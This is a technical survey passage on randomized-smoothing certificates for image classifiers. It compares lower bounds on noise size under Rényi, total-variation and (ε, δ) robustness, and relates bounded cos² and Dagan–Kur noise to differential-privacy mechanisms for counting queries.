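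To get the constant, divide the summed noise by √d, which gives a symmetric variable S with standard deviation σ. Let the classifier answer A when S is below a threshold a and B when S is above a threshold b, with other labels in between. Choose the thresholds so that the vote shares are p_A and p_B. Chebyshev's inequality for symmetric variables limits the probability that S exceeds k to σ²/(2k²). So a is at most σ/√(2(1−p_A)), and b is at most σ/√(2p_B). A shift of Euclidean length (a + b)/2 along the all-ones direction makes A and B tie. Converting this length into an ℓp norm gives

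r ≤ σ/(2√2·d^(1/2−1/p)) · (1/√(1−p_A) + 1/√p_B).

When p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, each term in the bracket is 10, so the ceiling is 7.07σ/d^(1/2−1/p). The formula of Cohen and colleagues gives a Gaussian radius of 2.33σ/d^(1/2−1/p), so the ceiling is 3.0 times the Gaussian radius in any dimension. The ratio is 1.7 when p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, which is close to its smallest value when p_A + p_B = 1. It rises to 7.2 at 0.999 and 0.001, and to 4.4 at 0.6 and 0.4.

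Most of this ratio comes from the looseness of Chebyshev's inequality, which has to hold for every symmetric variable with the given variance. A sum of thousands of independent coordinates is nearly normal unless the individual coordinates have extremely heavy tails. When it is nearly normal, the thresholds a and b are close to those for Gaussian noise, and the ceiling falls to about the Gaussian radius. So if the distribution of one coordinate has finite variance and stays fixed as d grows, any advantage of independent noise over Gaussian noise of the same variance shrinks to zero.

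Kumar and colleagues make a related improvement for generalized Gaussian noise, whose density falls off as exp(−|zᵢ/b|^q) in each coordinate. They replace 1/√(1−p_A) with a term that grows like √(log(1/(1−p_A))), as the Gaussian radius does. The gap then stays within a constant factor even when the vote is nearly unanimous.

The Chebyshev argument uses independence only to calculate the variance of the sum, so the same ceiling applies to any symmetric noise with uncorrelated coordinates, including the exponential noise that Zheng and colleagues tested. The argument doesn't cover noise with strong correlations between pixels, because the errors in the sum may not cancel. The theorem of Blum and colleagues covers that case, as they point out in their journal version when comparing the two papers.

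Some distributions certify much smaller radii than the common upper bound allows. Kumar and colleagues show that noise uniform in a cube of fixed size certifies an ℓp radius of at most order 1/d^(1−1/p), which is smaller than the Gaussian's by a factor of √d. If a cube of half-width h is shifted by t in every coordinate, the fraction that overlaps the original is (1 − t/(2h))^d, which is close to zero once t is much larger than h/d. With vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01 and noise of standard deviation σ, the ℓ∞ radius is 2.33σ/d for the cube and 2.33σ/√d for the Gaussian. On ImageNet, the cube would need 388 times the standard deviation to match the Gaussian's radius.

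For noise uniform in an ℓ1 ball (the set of vectors whose coordinates' absolute values sum to at most b), they prove a limit of order 1/d when b is fixed. But the standard deviation of each coordinate is about √2·b/d, so the noise shrinks at the same rate. Relative to the noise per pixel, the limit doesn't decline with d, and the general ceiling for uncorrelated noise is stronger for p above 2.

### A limit based on accuracy instead of noise

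Yang and colleagues, discussing the result of Blum and colleagues, object that large noise is only indirect evidence that a classifier must fail. For example, adding a random multiple of 10 to every pixel produces enormous noise, but anyone can recover the image exactly because each original pixel lies between 0 and 1. Such noise provides no robustness certificate, but it shows that large noise need not destroy information.

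Yang and colleagues therefore replace the noise measure with a minimal condition on accuracy. A smoothing scheme assigns to each input x a distribution of noisy inputs, and the shape of that distribution may change with x. They call a scheme useful, with parameters r, s and m, if it satisfies two conditions:

- Any two-label classifier that gives a label at least 1/2 + s of the vote at x still gives it at least 1/2 at every input within distance r.
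- For any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some classifier's vote shares differ by at least m.

The accuracy condition is weak because the classifier that separates the two inputs can be chosen with full knowledge of both. If m tends to zero, no statistical test can reliably tell the two noisy inputs apart, so no classifier could confidently give them different labels.

The proof treats smoothing as a map from images to probability distributions and measures the distance between distributions by total variation. Robustness requires that inputs within distance r of each other map to distributions at most 2s apart, and usefulness requires that distant inputs map to distributions at least m apart. A map that meets both requirements must preserve the geometry of the input space reasonably well, and a classical invariant called cotype limits how well any map can do so.

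The obstacle is easiest to see for ℓ∞. Take d perturbations that each change a different pixel by 1, and add them up with random signs. The result changes every pixel by 1, so its ℓ∞ size is still 1. In a space of distributions, combining d differences of size 1 with random signs gives a total of order at least √d on average. Any copy of the ℓ∞ geometry in that space must therefore distort some distances by a factor of order √d relative to others. For ℓp with p above 2 the factor is d^(1/2−1/p), and for ℓ2 it is constant. Yang and colleagues conclude that for p of 2 or more

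r ≤ K·(s/m)^(1/4)·d^(1/p−1/2),

where K is a universal constant whose value they don't calculate.

Gaussian noise has the same dependence on d, so for fixed s and m it attains the limit up to a constant factor. For small s and m, the widest Gaussian that still separates inputs at distance 1 has σ of about 1/(m√(2π)), which gives a radius of about (s/m)·d^(1/p−1/2). The dependence on s/m doesn't match, however. The theorem requires s/m to be below a constant that the proof sets at 1/162, and at that value the fourth root of s/m is already 45 times s/m.

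Since m can't exceed 1, this requirement also means s must be below 0.0062, so the proof covers only schemes that protect votes as narrow as 50.6% to 49.4%. It doesn't directly limit a scheme that protects only votes of 90% or more. Blum and colleagues' theorem has no such threshold, but it bounds the size of the noise, not the accuracy.

Gaussian noise is optimal in its dependence on d for p of 2 or more, the range that the other lower bounds cover. Yang and colleagues state that this holds for every p from 1 to infinity, but for p below 2 the claim conflicts with their own accuracy condition. Two images that differ by 1/d in every pixel are at ℓ1 distance 1, but their Euclidean distance is 1/√d. A classifier can distinguish them under Gaussian noise only if σ shrinks like 1/√d. The certified radius then shrinks with σ, while the theorem permits a constant radius, which uniform noise in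 a cube achieves for ℓ1.

The limit applies to certificates that use only label frequencies under noise. Yang and colleagues suggest using extra information about the base classifier as one way to avoid it.

### Why an ℓ2 radius can seem to shrink like 1/√d

In the results so far, dimension is not a problem for Gaussian smoothing when perturbations are measured in ℓ2. For fixed vote shares and fixed σ, the radius found by Cohen and colleagues doesn't depend on d. *Completing the Picture* (Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) appears to contradict this. It proves limits on the ℓ2 radius with a factor of order 1/√d for any continuous noise distribution symmetric about the origin, which includes Gaussian noise.

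Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restate the first of these limits as

r < (5/√d)·B,

where B is the radius of the ball around the origin that contains a fraction p_A/(1 − 5·10⁻⁷) of the noise. For practical purposes, B is the radius that contains a share p_A of it.

The proof uses the fact that, in high dimensions, a vector of length B has a component of typical size B/√d along a random direction, and a component above 5B/√d is about as rare as a five-standard-deviation event. So there is some direction along which almost none of the noise inside the ball of radius B goes beyond 5B/√d. If the base classifier answers A everywhere in the ball except the thin cap beyond that distance, A's vote share is at least p_A. If the input is then shifted by 5B/√d towards the cap, the classifier can answer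 A only when the noise points away from the shift. By symmetry, that happens at most half the time, so A no longer has a majority.

B also grows with d, because in high dimension nearly all draws of Gaussian noise have length close to σ√d. The √d in B cancels the 1/√d in front, which leaves a limit of about 5σ that is essentially independent of dimension. With p_A = 0.999, B is 57.6σ on CIFAR-10 and 390σ on ImageNet, and the limits are 5.2σ and 5.0σ. The actual Gaussian radius is also essentially independent of dimension, at 3.09σ on both datasets.

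A decline appears only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as d grows. Wu and colleagues fix it in their poster's plot by setting σ = 1/√d, as do Xia and colleagues in their plot. The radius of Cohen and colleagues then falls too, from 0.056 on CIFAR-10 to 0.008 on ImageNet, because σ falls by the same proportion. But the method doesn't require σ to shrink. This rule would give σ = 0.0026 on ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues used values from 0.25 to 1.0.

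The same substitution changes the interpretation of Xia and colleagues' proposed remedy. They split an image into two interleaved sub-images with m and n pixels, smooth each separately and combine the votes. In their account, the limit then declines more slowly, in proportion to 1/√m + 1/√n. With σ fixed, the ball for each sub-image shrinks to about σ√m or σ√n, and the combined limit is about 7.1σ, compared with 5σ for ordinary smoothing. Splitting the image therefore raises the limit by a factor of √2 at every image size, which may well be worth having, but it doesn't slow the rate of decline.

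Wu and colleagues' theorem remains informative for noise with infinite variance, unlike a bound on E‖z‖₂², because B is a quantile of the noise's length and not an average. For spherically symmetric noise, they extend the theorem to ℓp radii by replacing 5/√d with 5/d^(1−1/p). Substituting σ√d for B then gives 5σ/d^(1/2−1/p), the same rate that Kumar and colleagues found for independent noise.

The table lists the results, with L = r·d^(1/2−1/p) and p ≥ 2. Vote shares are 0.99 and 0.01 wherever a number depends on them.

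| Result | Robustness condition | Noise measure | Limit | Gaussian noise | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | D_MR with parameter ε | E‖z‖∞ | at least order L/√ε | about L√(ln d)/√ε | order √(log d) |
| Blum and colleagues | Total variation at most δ | E‖z‖₂² | at least dL²(1−δ)/(800δ²) | dL²/(2πδ²) | factor 127/(1−δ) |
| The same, with the sharper constant (ℓ2, or the two image sizes) | Total variation at most δ | E‖z‖₂² | at least dL²(1−δ²)/(12δ²) | dL²/(2πδ²) | factor at most 1.9/(1−δ²); none for ℓ2 as d grows |
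| Blum and colleagues | Total variation at most δ | E‖z‖∞ | at least L(1−δ)/(24δ) | about 0.56·L√(ln d)/δ | order √(log d) |
| Kumar and colleagues | Label fixed for given vote shares; independent symmetric noise | Standard deviation σ | at least 0.14·L | 0.43·L | factor 3.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Votes above 1/2 + s keep their majority | Separation m between inputs at distance 1 | r at most K(s/m)^(1/4)·d^(1/p−1/2) | r about (s/m)·d^(1/p−1/2) | constant for fixed s and m, value unknown |
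| Wu and colleagues | Label fixed for given vote shares; symmetric noise, ℓ2 | Radius B of the ball with 99% of the noise | at least 0.20·r√d | about 0.44·r√d | factor 2.2 |

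## Noise distributions that remove the logarithmic gap under other definitions

When noise is measured by its largest coordinate, Gaussian noise exceeds the lower bounds for both D_MR robustness and total variation by a factor of √(log d). Under total variation, another distribution, whose coordinates never exceed a fixed size, attains the lower bound up to a constant factor in every dimension, so the gap is specific to Gaussian noise. The gap also disappears under (ε, δ) robustness, which poses a problem equivalent to one that differential privacy researchers worked on between 2015 and 2021.

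### Noise with a ceiling

Let each coordinate of the noise be an independent draw from the density

g(x) = (1/s)·cos²(πx/2s) for x between −s and s,

and zero elsewhere. This is a single smooth hump that reaches zero at ±s with zero slope. No coordinate can exceed s, so the largest coordinate grows with d only if s has to grow.

To find the s that protects against a shift v, let p be the joint density of the noise and q the same density shifted by v. Define their overlap as A = ∫√(pq), which is 1 for identical densities and 0 for densities that never meet. Since |p − q| = |√p − √q|·(√p + √q), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

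TV² ≤ ¼ · ∫(√p − √q)² · ∫(√p + √q)² = 1 − A² ≤ 2(1 − A).

√(1 − A) is the Hellinger distance, which is convenient here because the overlaps of independent coordinates multiply. If A₁(t) is the overlap of g with a copy of itself shifted by t, then A is the product of A₁(v₁), …, A₁(v_d). Every factor lies between 0 and 1, so 1 − A is at most the sum of the terms 1 − A₁(vᵢ).

That leaves a calculation for one coordinate. Write ψ(x) = cos(πx/2s)/√s for the square root of g. Then 1 − A₁(t) is half the integral of (ψ(x) − ψ(x − t))². A shift by t changes a function by at most t times its slope, in the root-mean-square sense, so this is at most ½t²∫ψ′² = ½t²(π/2s)². Adding up the coordinates gives

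TV ≤ π‖v‖₂/(2s).

Setting s = πr/(2δ) keeps the total variation distance at or below δ for every ℓ2 shift of length up to r, regardless of the dimension d. For ℓp perturbations with p above 2, L = r·d^(1/2−1/p) replaces r, as it did for Gaussian noise.

By the one-dimensional lemma of Blum and colleagues, the mean absolute size of any single coordinate is at least r(1−δ)²/(8δ), so the same bound holds for the largest coordinate. The ceiling s is 4π/(1−δ)² times this bound, a factor between 12.6 and 50 for the values of δ that can certify a vote. Adding uniform noise, the technique that sharpened the bound on squared length, also raises this lower bound to r(1−δ)/(4δ), which reduces the factor to between 6.3 and 12.6. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the lower bound of L(1−δ)/(24δ) leaves a larger factor, 38/(1−δ), which also doesn't depend on d.

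Uniform noise in a cube is also bounded, but its density drops abruptly to zero at the edges, so its certified radius falls behind the Gaussian's as d grows. Cos² noise avoids this because its density tapers to zero. Suppose an adversary moves every pixel by r/√d. In each coordinate, the shifted noise can't reach a strip at one edge of the original range. The expected number of coordinates in which the original noise falls in this strip is √d·r/(2s) for uniform noise, but about 0.82(r/s)³/√d for cos² noise, which shrinks as d grows.

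Cutting off a Gaussian at c standard deviations doesn't remove the logarithmic factor, because the density still jumps at the cut. The expected number of coordinates in the uncovered strips is about √d·φ(c)·r/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. To keep this number small with σ of order r, c must be of order √(log d).

### Which noise is smaller

Gaussian noise gives the same total variation guarantee with σ = r/(δ√(2π)), or about 0.40r/δ, which is almost exactly the least σ that works when δ is small. The table compares Gaussian and cos² noise in multiples of r/δ. The figures for the largest coordinate are medians over draws of the noise.

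| Noise | Largest coordinate, CIFAR-10 | Largest coordinate, ImageNet | Standard deviation per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.47 | 1.83 | 0.40 |
| cos², with s = 1.57r/δ (Hellinger) | 1.49 | 1.55 | 0.57 |
| cos², with s = 1.25r/δ (direct calculation) | 1.19 | 1.24 | 0.45 |

With the s just derived, cos² noise has a slightly larger maximum than Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 and a smaller one on ImageNet. But the comparison is biased against cos² noise, because the Hellinger argument is loose. The same argument would give σ = 0.50r/δ for Gaussian noise, 25% more than necessary.

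A direct calculation removes the excess. The total variation distance is at most half the expected absolute value of the sum of vᵢ·g′(zᵢ)/g(zᵢ). For cos² noise, g′/g at z equals −(π/s)·tan(πz/2s), and the tangent is distributed as a Student's t variable with three degrees of freedom divided by √3. Because Student's t is a mixture of normal distributions centred at zero, the expected absolute value of the sum is at most √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which is π‖v‖₂/s. This gives TV ≤ √(π/2)·‖v‖₂/s, so s = 1.25r/δ is enough.

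The last row of the table uses this value. The largest coordinate is 19% smaller than the Gaussian's on CIFAR-10 and 32% smaller on ImageNet, and the gap grows with d. But the standard deviation per pixel is 14% larger, so the expected squared length is 29% larger. Which noise is smaller therefore depends on whether we measure E‖z‖∞ or E‖z‖₂².

Fisher information explains the reversal. For one coordinate with noise density g, it is I = ∫(g′)²/g, which measures how sensitive the density is to a small shift. The Hellinger bound for independent noise is ½√I·‖v‖₂. In *Ensuring Privacy with Constrained Additive Noise by Minimizing Fisher Information*, Farokhi and Sandberg (2018) looked for the noise that minimizes the total Fisher information over all coordinates. One of their examples was a server that publishes household electricity readings, where unbounded noise could produce impossible values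 such as negative consumption. The minimizer is independent cos² noise when the noise must stay inside a box, and Gaussian noise when only its mean square is limited.

The result for the box also covers smooth joint densities with dependent coordinates, so no such noise with the same ceiling can improve the Hellinger bound for ℓ2 shifts. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes a related principle. When one person's record has little effect on the answer, the best noise minimizes Fisher information, and its density is found by solving Schrödinger's equation. The simplest case is the cos² density, which is the density of the lowest energy state of a particle in a box.

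Reducing the largest noise coordinate doesn't make ℓ∞ certificates on ImageNet practical. In the earlier example, with a radius of 2/255 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, switching from Gaussian noise lowers the typical largest coordinate from about 13 to 9.4 but raises the standard deviation per pixel from 2.9 to 3.4.

### Queries in place of pixels

In differential privacy, the corresponding problem is to answer d counting queries, such as how many people in a database smoke, and add noise to each answer. One person's record can change all d counts, each by at most 1, so the vector of true answers moves by at most 1 in the ℓ∞ norm.

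Ganesh and Zhao (2020), in *Privately Answering Counting Queries with Generalized Gaussian Mechanisms*, define privacy by requiring the (ε, δ) inequality for any two vectors of answers whose ℓ∞ distance is at most 1. This is the definition of (ε, δ) robustness at ℓ∞ radius 1, with queries in place of pixels. The worst error over the d answers is ‖z‖∞, the largest absolute value of any noise coordinate. Multiplying the noise by r turns any additive mechanism for d counting queries into a smoothing mechanism for ℓ∞ radius r.

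*Open Problem* (Steinke and Ullman, 2019) cites an earlier result that, for this problem, it suffices to consider additive noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the data.

δ is typically smaller in privacy than in smoothing. In privacy, δ limits how often a serious leak can occur, and Sarwate and colleagues give typical targets between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵. In smoothing, δ can be as large as 0.1 if the vote is lopsided.

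For a fixed δ of that size, cos² noise removes the logarithmic gap under (ε, δ) robustness. A total variation distance of at most δ implies (ε, δ) robustness for every ε ≥ 0. Conversely, an (ε, δ)-robust mechanism has a total variation distance of at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). This bound is below 1, so the total variation lower bounds still apply. The remaining gap is a factor that depends on ε and δ but not on d.

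Cos² noise is much less suitable for the tiny δ that privacy requires. Suppose the ceiling is s = c·r√d for an ℓ∞ radius of r. If every pixel shifts by r, some coordinate lands outside the range of the shifted noise with probability about 0.82/(c³√d), and δ can't be smaller than that. On ImageNet with c = 10, this lower bound on δ is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. For a fixed c it falls only like 1/√d, which is too slow for a method meant to work at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ or below.

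### From √(log d) to a constant

For (ε, δ) robustness at ℓ∞ radius r, Steinke and Ullman's 2015 lower bound becomes E‖z‖∞ ≥ Ω(r√(d·log(1/δ))/ε). Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of this order, but its largest coordinate is bigger by a factor of √(log d). Steinke and Ullman reduced this factor to √(log log d) in the same paper by correcting the worst errors after adding the noise.

Their method first adds Gaussian noise, using half of the privacy budget, and then sets a target of 8σ√(log log d) for the worst error. The chance that one coordinate's error exceeds half the target is at most 1/(log d)⁸, so with high probability no more than 2d/(log d)⁸ coordinates have errors that large. The other half of the budget goes to the sparse vector algorithm, a standard tool that privately finds and estimates the few large values in a long list. The noise this algorithm needs grows with the square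 root of the number of values it must correct, which is smaller than √d by a factor of order (log d)⁴. The noise also grows with a second factor of order (log d)⁴, which controls the chance of failure and cancels that reduction. The correction therefore needs no more noise, up to a constant, than the Gaussian step.

This improvement is only asymptotic. At the sizes of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the target is 11.5σ and 12.6σ, while the largest coordinate of uncorrected Gaussian noise is about 3.7σ and 4.6σ. The number of corrections the method allows, 2d/(log d)⁸, is below 0.001 in both cases. With these constants, the target falls below the usual Gaussian estimate, σ√(2 ln d), only when d exceeds about 10⁷⁰. Steinke and Ullman say they did not try to optimize the constants.

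The remaining gap was posed as an open problem in 2019. A solution would be a mechanism whose expected worst error is at most a constant times √d, where the constant depends only on the privacy parameters.

Ganesh and Zhao came closer with generalized Gaussian noise, whose coordinates are independent with density proportional to exp(−|x/σ|^q). A larger exponent q thins the tails, so the largest coordinate is only of order σ(log d)^(1/q). But it also makes the density flatter in the middle and steeper at the sides, which makes shifts easier to detect, and σ must grow as √q to compensate. If q is of order log log d, the factor (log d)^(1/q) is bounded and the total excess is √(log log d). This matches the earlier result with independent noise that is easy to sample. Choosing q of order log log log d and then applying the sparse vector correction reduces the excess to √(log log log d).

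We can also learn little about images from the asymptotic results, because log log d is 2.1 for CIFAR-10 and 2.5 for ImageNet, and Gaussian noise already has q = 2.

### Bounded noise that works for small δ

Dagan and Kur (2021), in *A bounded-noise mechanism for differential privacy*, removed the last factor with independent noise that has a ceiling. One of their densities, for noise between −R and R, is proportional to

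exp(−1/(1 − (x/R)²)^k), for a fixed k of at least 2.

With R of order r√(d·log(1/δ))/ε, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-robust at ℓ∞ radius r for ε up to 1. This matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The limit on the largest coordinate holds in every draw, whereas earlier methods guarantee it only with high probability. Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi independently reached the same rate with an iterative correction method, which also works for values of δ too small for Dagan and Kur's noise.

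The density resembles cos² in shape but falls to zero faster than any power of the distance from the edge. The uncovered strips therefore contain far less probability, so δ can be much smaller.

The proof follows the logarithm of the density ratio between the original and shifted noise. It is enough to show that this logarithm exceeds ε with probability at most δ. Write the density as proportional to exp(−f(x/R)) and rescale the noise, so that ηᵢ = zᵢ/R lies between −1 and 1. A shift of at most r in each pixel changes ηᵢ by uᵢr/R, where uᵢ lies between −1 and 1. To first order, the log ratio is then

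(r/R)·Σ uᵢ·f′(ηᵢ).

The terms have mean zero because the noise is symmetric, so they largely cancel. For fixed δ, their sum behaves like a normal variable with standard deviation of order r√d/R. Taking R of order r√(d·log(1/δ))/ε keeps this sum below ε/2 except with probability δ/2. The sum of the second-order terms is of order r²d·log(1/δ)/R², and the same R can also keep it below ε/2.

Because f′ is unbounded near the edges, a single coordinate close to ±R can contribute a very large term. The tail of each term is too heavy for the usual exponential inequalities, which need an expectation that is infinite here. Dagan and Kur therefore cap each term at a chosen level, apply the standard inequality to the capped sum, and separately bound the chance that any term exceeds the cap. This truncation works only while the many ordinary terms, rather than one extreme term, determine how often the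 sum is large. As δ falls, the extreme terms eventually dominate, which limits how small δ can be.

For the density above, the proof holds for δ as small as exp(−C·d^(k/(k+2))), where C depends on k. With k = 2, this is exp(−C√d). A steeper choice, f(η) = exp(exp(1/(1 − η²))), extends the range to about exp(−C·d/(log² d·log⁴ log d)). Noise of this kind cannot extend the range much further. Dagan and Kur prove that if independent bounded noise with a single central peak is (1, δ)-robust at radius 1, its ceiling must be at least of order log(1/δ)·log d. At δ = e^(−d), this bound is of order d·log d, whereas other mechanisms need only order d. Certifying images does not require a δ anywhere near these limits.

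They compared their noise numerically with the Gaussian, using k = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The comparison slightly favours the Gaussian, because they used its exact optimal scale but only an upper bound on the scale needed for their own noise. At d = 1,000, the two had the same 95% limit on the largest coordinate. At d = 1,000,000, the bounded noise's 95% limit was 29% lower, and its maximum possible size was 28% below the Gaussian's 99.9% limit. Both image sizes lie between these two dimensions, so the saving at the same ε and δ would be between zero and 29%. They left out the other improved mechanisms because the constants in those bounds are much worse.

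### What bounded noise would offer an image classifier

Nobody appears to have used cos² noise or Dagan and Kur's noise in published ℓ2 or ℓ∞ certificates for images. Uniform noise, which is also bounded, is an established choice for ℓ1 certificates. When Cohen and colleagues introduced their Gaussian certificate, they suspected that "other, as-yet-unknown noise distributions" might suit other norms, but closing the logarithmic gap doesn't by itself produce a better certificate.

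With cos² noise, the direct calculation certifies that the label can't change for any perturbation of ℓ2 length below s(p_A − p_B)/√(2π). For vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel, this radius is 0.44. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation certifies 0.52 by the total variation argument and 0.64 by the worst-case set. A worst-case calculation for cos² noise would give a larger radius than 0.44, but in high dimensions it would still be smaller than the Gaussian worst-case radius. Against a small shift spread over many pixels, independent noise behaves like Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/√I. For cos² noise that is s/π, which is 12% less than its actual standard deviation.

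Bounded noise would help only if networks tolerate it better than Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, for example because rare extreme pixels do disproportionate damage. A large benefit seems unlikely, since only a few of the thousands of pixels in an image are extreme, but testing a trained classifier could settle the matter.

### Why bounded noise fails under Rényi divergence

None of this closes the gap that Zheng and colleagues left, because bounded noise can never be D_MR-robust. Any shift, however small, leaves part of the original range uncovered, which makes the Rényi divergence infinite, as in the earlier example of uniform noise on an interval. This is true however wide the noise is and whether or not its coordinates are independent.

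The uncovered part may be negligible in practice. For cos² noise on ImageNet, with a total variation distance of 0.4, shifting every pixel equally leaves a probability of about 0.00007 that some coordinate lands where the noise around the other input can't reach. This is too rare to change a vote share noticeably, and (ε, δ) robustness allows for it through δ. But D_MR robustness rules out any mechanism where such an event is possible, however rare. Steinke and Ullman stated their open problem for both kinds of guarantee, and the D_MR version requires noise that can reach every point in the space.

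## Whether the Rényi bounds themselves can be reached

Under D_MR robustness, Gaussian noise exceeds both lower bounds of Zheng and colleagues by a factor of order √(log d). For ℓ2 perturbations, the bound is too low. Every mechanism needs E‖z‖∞ of order r√(log d)/√ε, so none attains r/√ε, and Gaussian noise is the best possible in the limit of large d. For ℓ∞ perturbations, noise with dependent coordinates attains the bound up to a constant factor, but that constant is far too large for such noise to help with real images.

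The ℓ∞ case is the zero-concentrated version of Steinke and Ullman's open problem. The two mechanisms that solved the original problem were proved private only in the (ε, δ) sense. Dagan and Kur's bounded noise can't be D_MR-robust, but the solution in Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi's *On Avoiding the Union Bound When Answering Multiple Differentially Private Queries* (2020) carries over to the zero-concentrated version. The arguments below combine published lemmas, but these conclusions don't appear in the papers the lemmas come from.

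### How fast the tails can fall

Take any event S, and suppose it has probability p at one input and q at another input within distance r. Recording only whether S happened is post-processing, so it can't increase the Rényi divergence. This gives p^α·q^(1−α) ≤ e^(α(α−1)ε), or

ln(1/q) ≤ (α/(α−1))·ln(1/p) + αε.

D_MR robustness guarantees this for every order α above 1. The best choice, α = 1 + √(ln(1/p)/ε), turns it into

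√(ln(1/q)) ≤ √(ln(1/p)) + √ε.

We define the rarity of an event with probability p as √(ln(1/p)). An event with probability 1/2 has a rarity of 0.83, and one with probability 1/d has a rarity of √(ln d). Moving the input by r changes the rarity of any event by at most √ε, so moving it by kr, in k steps of r, changes the rarity by at most k√ε.

In differential privacy, a guarantee that protects one person's record also gives k people a weaker guarantee, a property called group privacy. The limit of k²εα on the divergence for k changed records, used in the information argument, is another form of this property. The limit is exact for Gaussian noise and steps in a straight line.

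The rule prevents the tails of the noise from falling much faster than those of a Gaussian, for which rarity grows linearly with distance. The rarity of Ganesh and Zhao's generalized Gaussian noise grows like |x|^(q/2), so the noise breaks the rule whenever its exponent q exceeds 2. When q > 2, the noise isn't D_MR-robust for any ε, however wide it is.

### No mechanism attains the ℓ2 bound

A packing argument shows that robustness would make each of many mutually exclusive events too likely. Here there is one event for each coordinate.

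We shift the input 0 by kr along coordinate i, in either the positive or the negative direction. Let Sᵢ be the event that coordinate i of the output is the largest in absolute value and has the same sign as the shift. Sᵢ happens whenever every coordinate of the noise z is smaller than kr in absolute value and zᵢ doesn't have the opposite sign to the shift. Every draw of zᵢ meets this second condition for at least one of the two directions, so in one of them Sᵢ has probability at least ½·P(‖z‖∞ < kr). We use that direction for coordinate i.

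Only one coordinate can be the largest, so the d events exclude each other. Without any shift, at least one of them must have probability 1/d or less, and hence a rarity of at least √(ln d). The shift can lower that rarity by at most k√ε. Therefore, as long as k√ε is below √(ln d),

P(‖z‖∞ < kr) ≤ 2·exp(−(√(ln d) − k√ε)²).

So the largest coordinate is unlikely to be much below r√(ln d)/√ε. Adding up these probabilities over k gives a bound on the mean:

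E‖z‖∞ ≥ (r/√ε)·(√(ln d) − 1.26) − r.

The final r appears because k must be a whole number, and it is negligible when ε is small. Gaussian noise needs approximately r√(ln d)/√ε. For fixed ε, the ratio between the two tends to 1 as d grows, so Gaussian noise attains the true minimum in the limit.

The table gives E‖z‖∞ as a multiple of r/√ε, for small ε.

| ℓ2 perturbations | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
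|---|---|---|
| Minimum from the information argument | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Minimum from the packing argument | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.6 | 3.3 |

The ratio of Gaussian noise to the proved minimum falls from 16 to 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and from 20 to 1.5 on ImageNet. At ε = 0.53, the largest value usable with vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, adding the probabilities term by term gives ratios of 2.2 and 1.8. This rules out a mechanism with a tenth of the Gaussian's noise, which the earlier constants allowed.

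This supports Zheng and colleagues' judgement that Gaussian noise is appropriate for ℓ2. The factor of √(log d) is unavoidable, which is a stronger reason than the small size of the gap. The factor of √(log k) in Bun and Steinke's result on histograms has the same source, because one record changes only one or two counts.

The proof uses only shifts of a single coordinate, which have the same size in every ℓp norm, so the bound holds for every p. When p is above 2 and d is large, the bound is weaker than the existing one of order r·d^(1/2−1/p)/√ε.

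### Independent noise can't attain the ℓ∞ bound

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the adversary can move all d pixels by r at once. If every pixel receives independent noise from the same distribution, the total divergence is d times that of a single pixel, so each pixel must satisfy the D_MR condition with ε/d in place of ε.

Now apply the rarity rule to one pixel. Its noise is non-negative with probability at least ½, or else non-positive with probability at least ½. Assume the first. Shifting the pixel by kr makes an output of kr or more at least an even chance, so without the shift the event zᵢ ≥ kr has a rarity of at most 0.83 + k√(ε/d). While that stays below √(ln d), each pixel exceeds kr with probability greater than 1/d, and at least one of the d pixels does so with probability greater than 63%. Rounding aside, the largest coordinate therefore often reaches

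r√(d/ε)·(√(ln d) − 0.83).

This grows at the same rate as the Gaussian's, and the ratio again tends to 1. A mechanism that attains r√(d/ε) must therefore use noise that is dependent across pixels. Under (ε, δ) robustness, by contrast, Dagan and Kur reach the optimal rate with independent noise.

### Finding and redrawing the large errors

Ghazi and colleagues build on Steinke and Ullman's method, which uses AboveThreshold to correct the largest Gaussian errors. AboveThreshold goes through the errors one at a time, adds fresh Laplace noise to each, and stops at the first one that exceeds a noisy threshold. Among d Laplace draws, the largest is of order log d times the noise scale. The threshold has to be at least that high, or the procedure will stop at coordinates that need no correction. This is why Steinke and Ullman's method can make only about d/(log d)² corrections.

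Ghazi and colleagues remove most of this overhead by checking the coordinates in random order. If a fraction γ of them have large errors, the procedure will probably find one within a small multiple of 1/γ coordinates. Only that many Laplace draws need to be small, so the threshold can be of order log(1/γ) instead of log d. Each correction adds little overhead while many errors are still large, and more as fewer remain.

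The algorithm works in stages, with 0.9^ℓ·d corrections in stage ℓ. Each correction replaces the selected answer with the true value plus new Laplace noise. Some corrections replace an answer that was already accurate, and some of the new noise draws are too large. Counting both kinds of mistake shows that, with high probability, the number of errors above the current threshold stays below twice the number of corrections in that stage. Once only about d/(log d)^10 large errors remain, an ordinary round of corrections removes them.

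We adapt this algorithm to D_MR robustness with two changes. We initialize the answers to x plus Gaussian noise instead of infinity. We also combine the steps by adding up their Rényi divergences, whereas the original privacy proof uses δ.

Each correction has two steps, the search and the redraw. Both satisfy pure differential privacy so, as with the exponential mechanism, a step with parameter η has divergence at most αη²/2 at every order α. Bounds of this form add up even if each step depends on the results of earlier ones, a rule that Nikolov and Tang (2023) restate as a lemma in *General Gaussian Noise Mechanisms and Their Optimality for Unbiased Mean Estimation*. With the parameters of Ghazi and colleagues, the bound for stage ℓ is proportional to (0.9/0.95)^ℓ/ℓ, so the total stays finite however many stages there are. The increases in the threshold add up to at most a fixed multiple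 of r√(d/ε), and the last round needs less noise than that when d is large.

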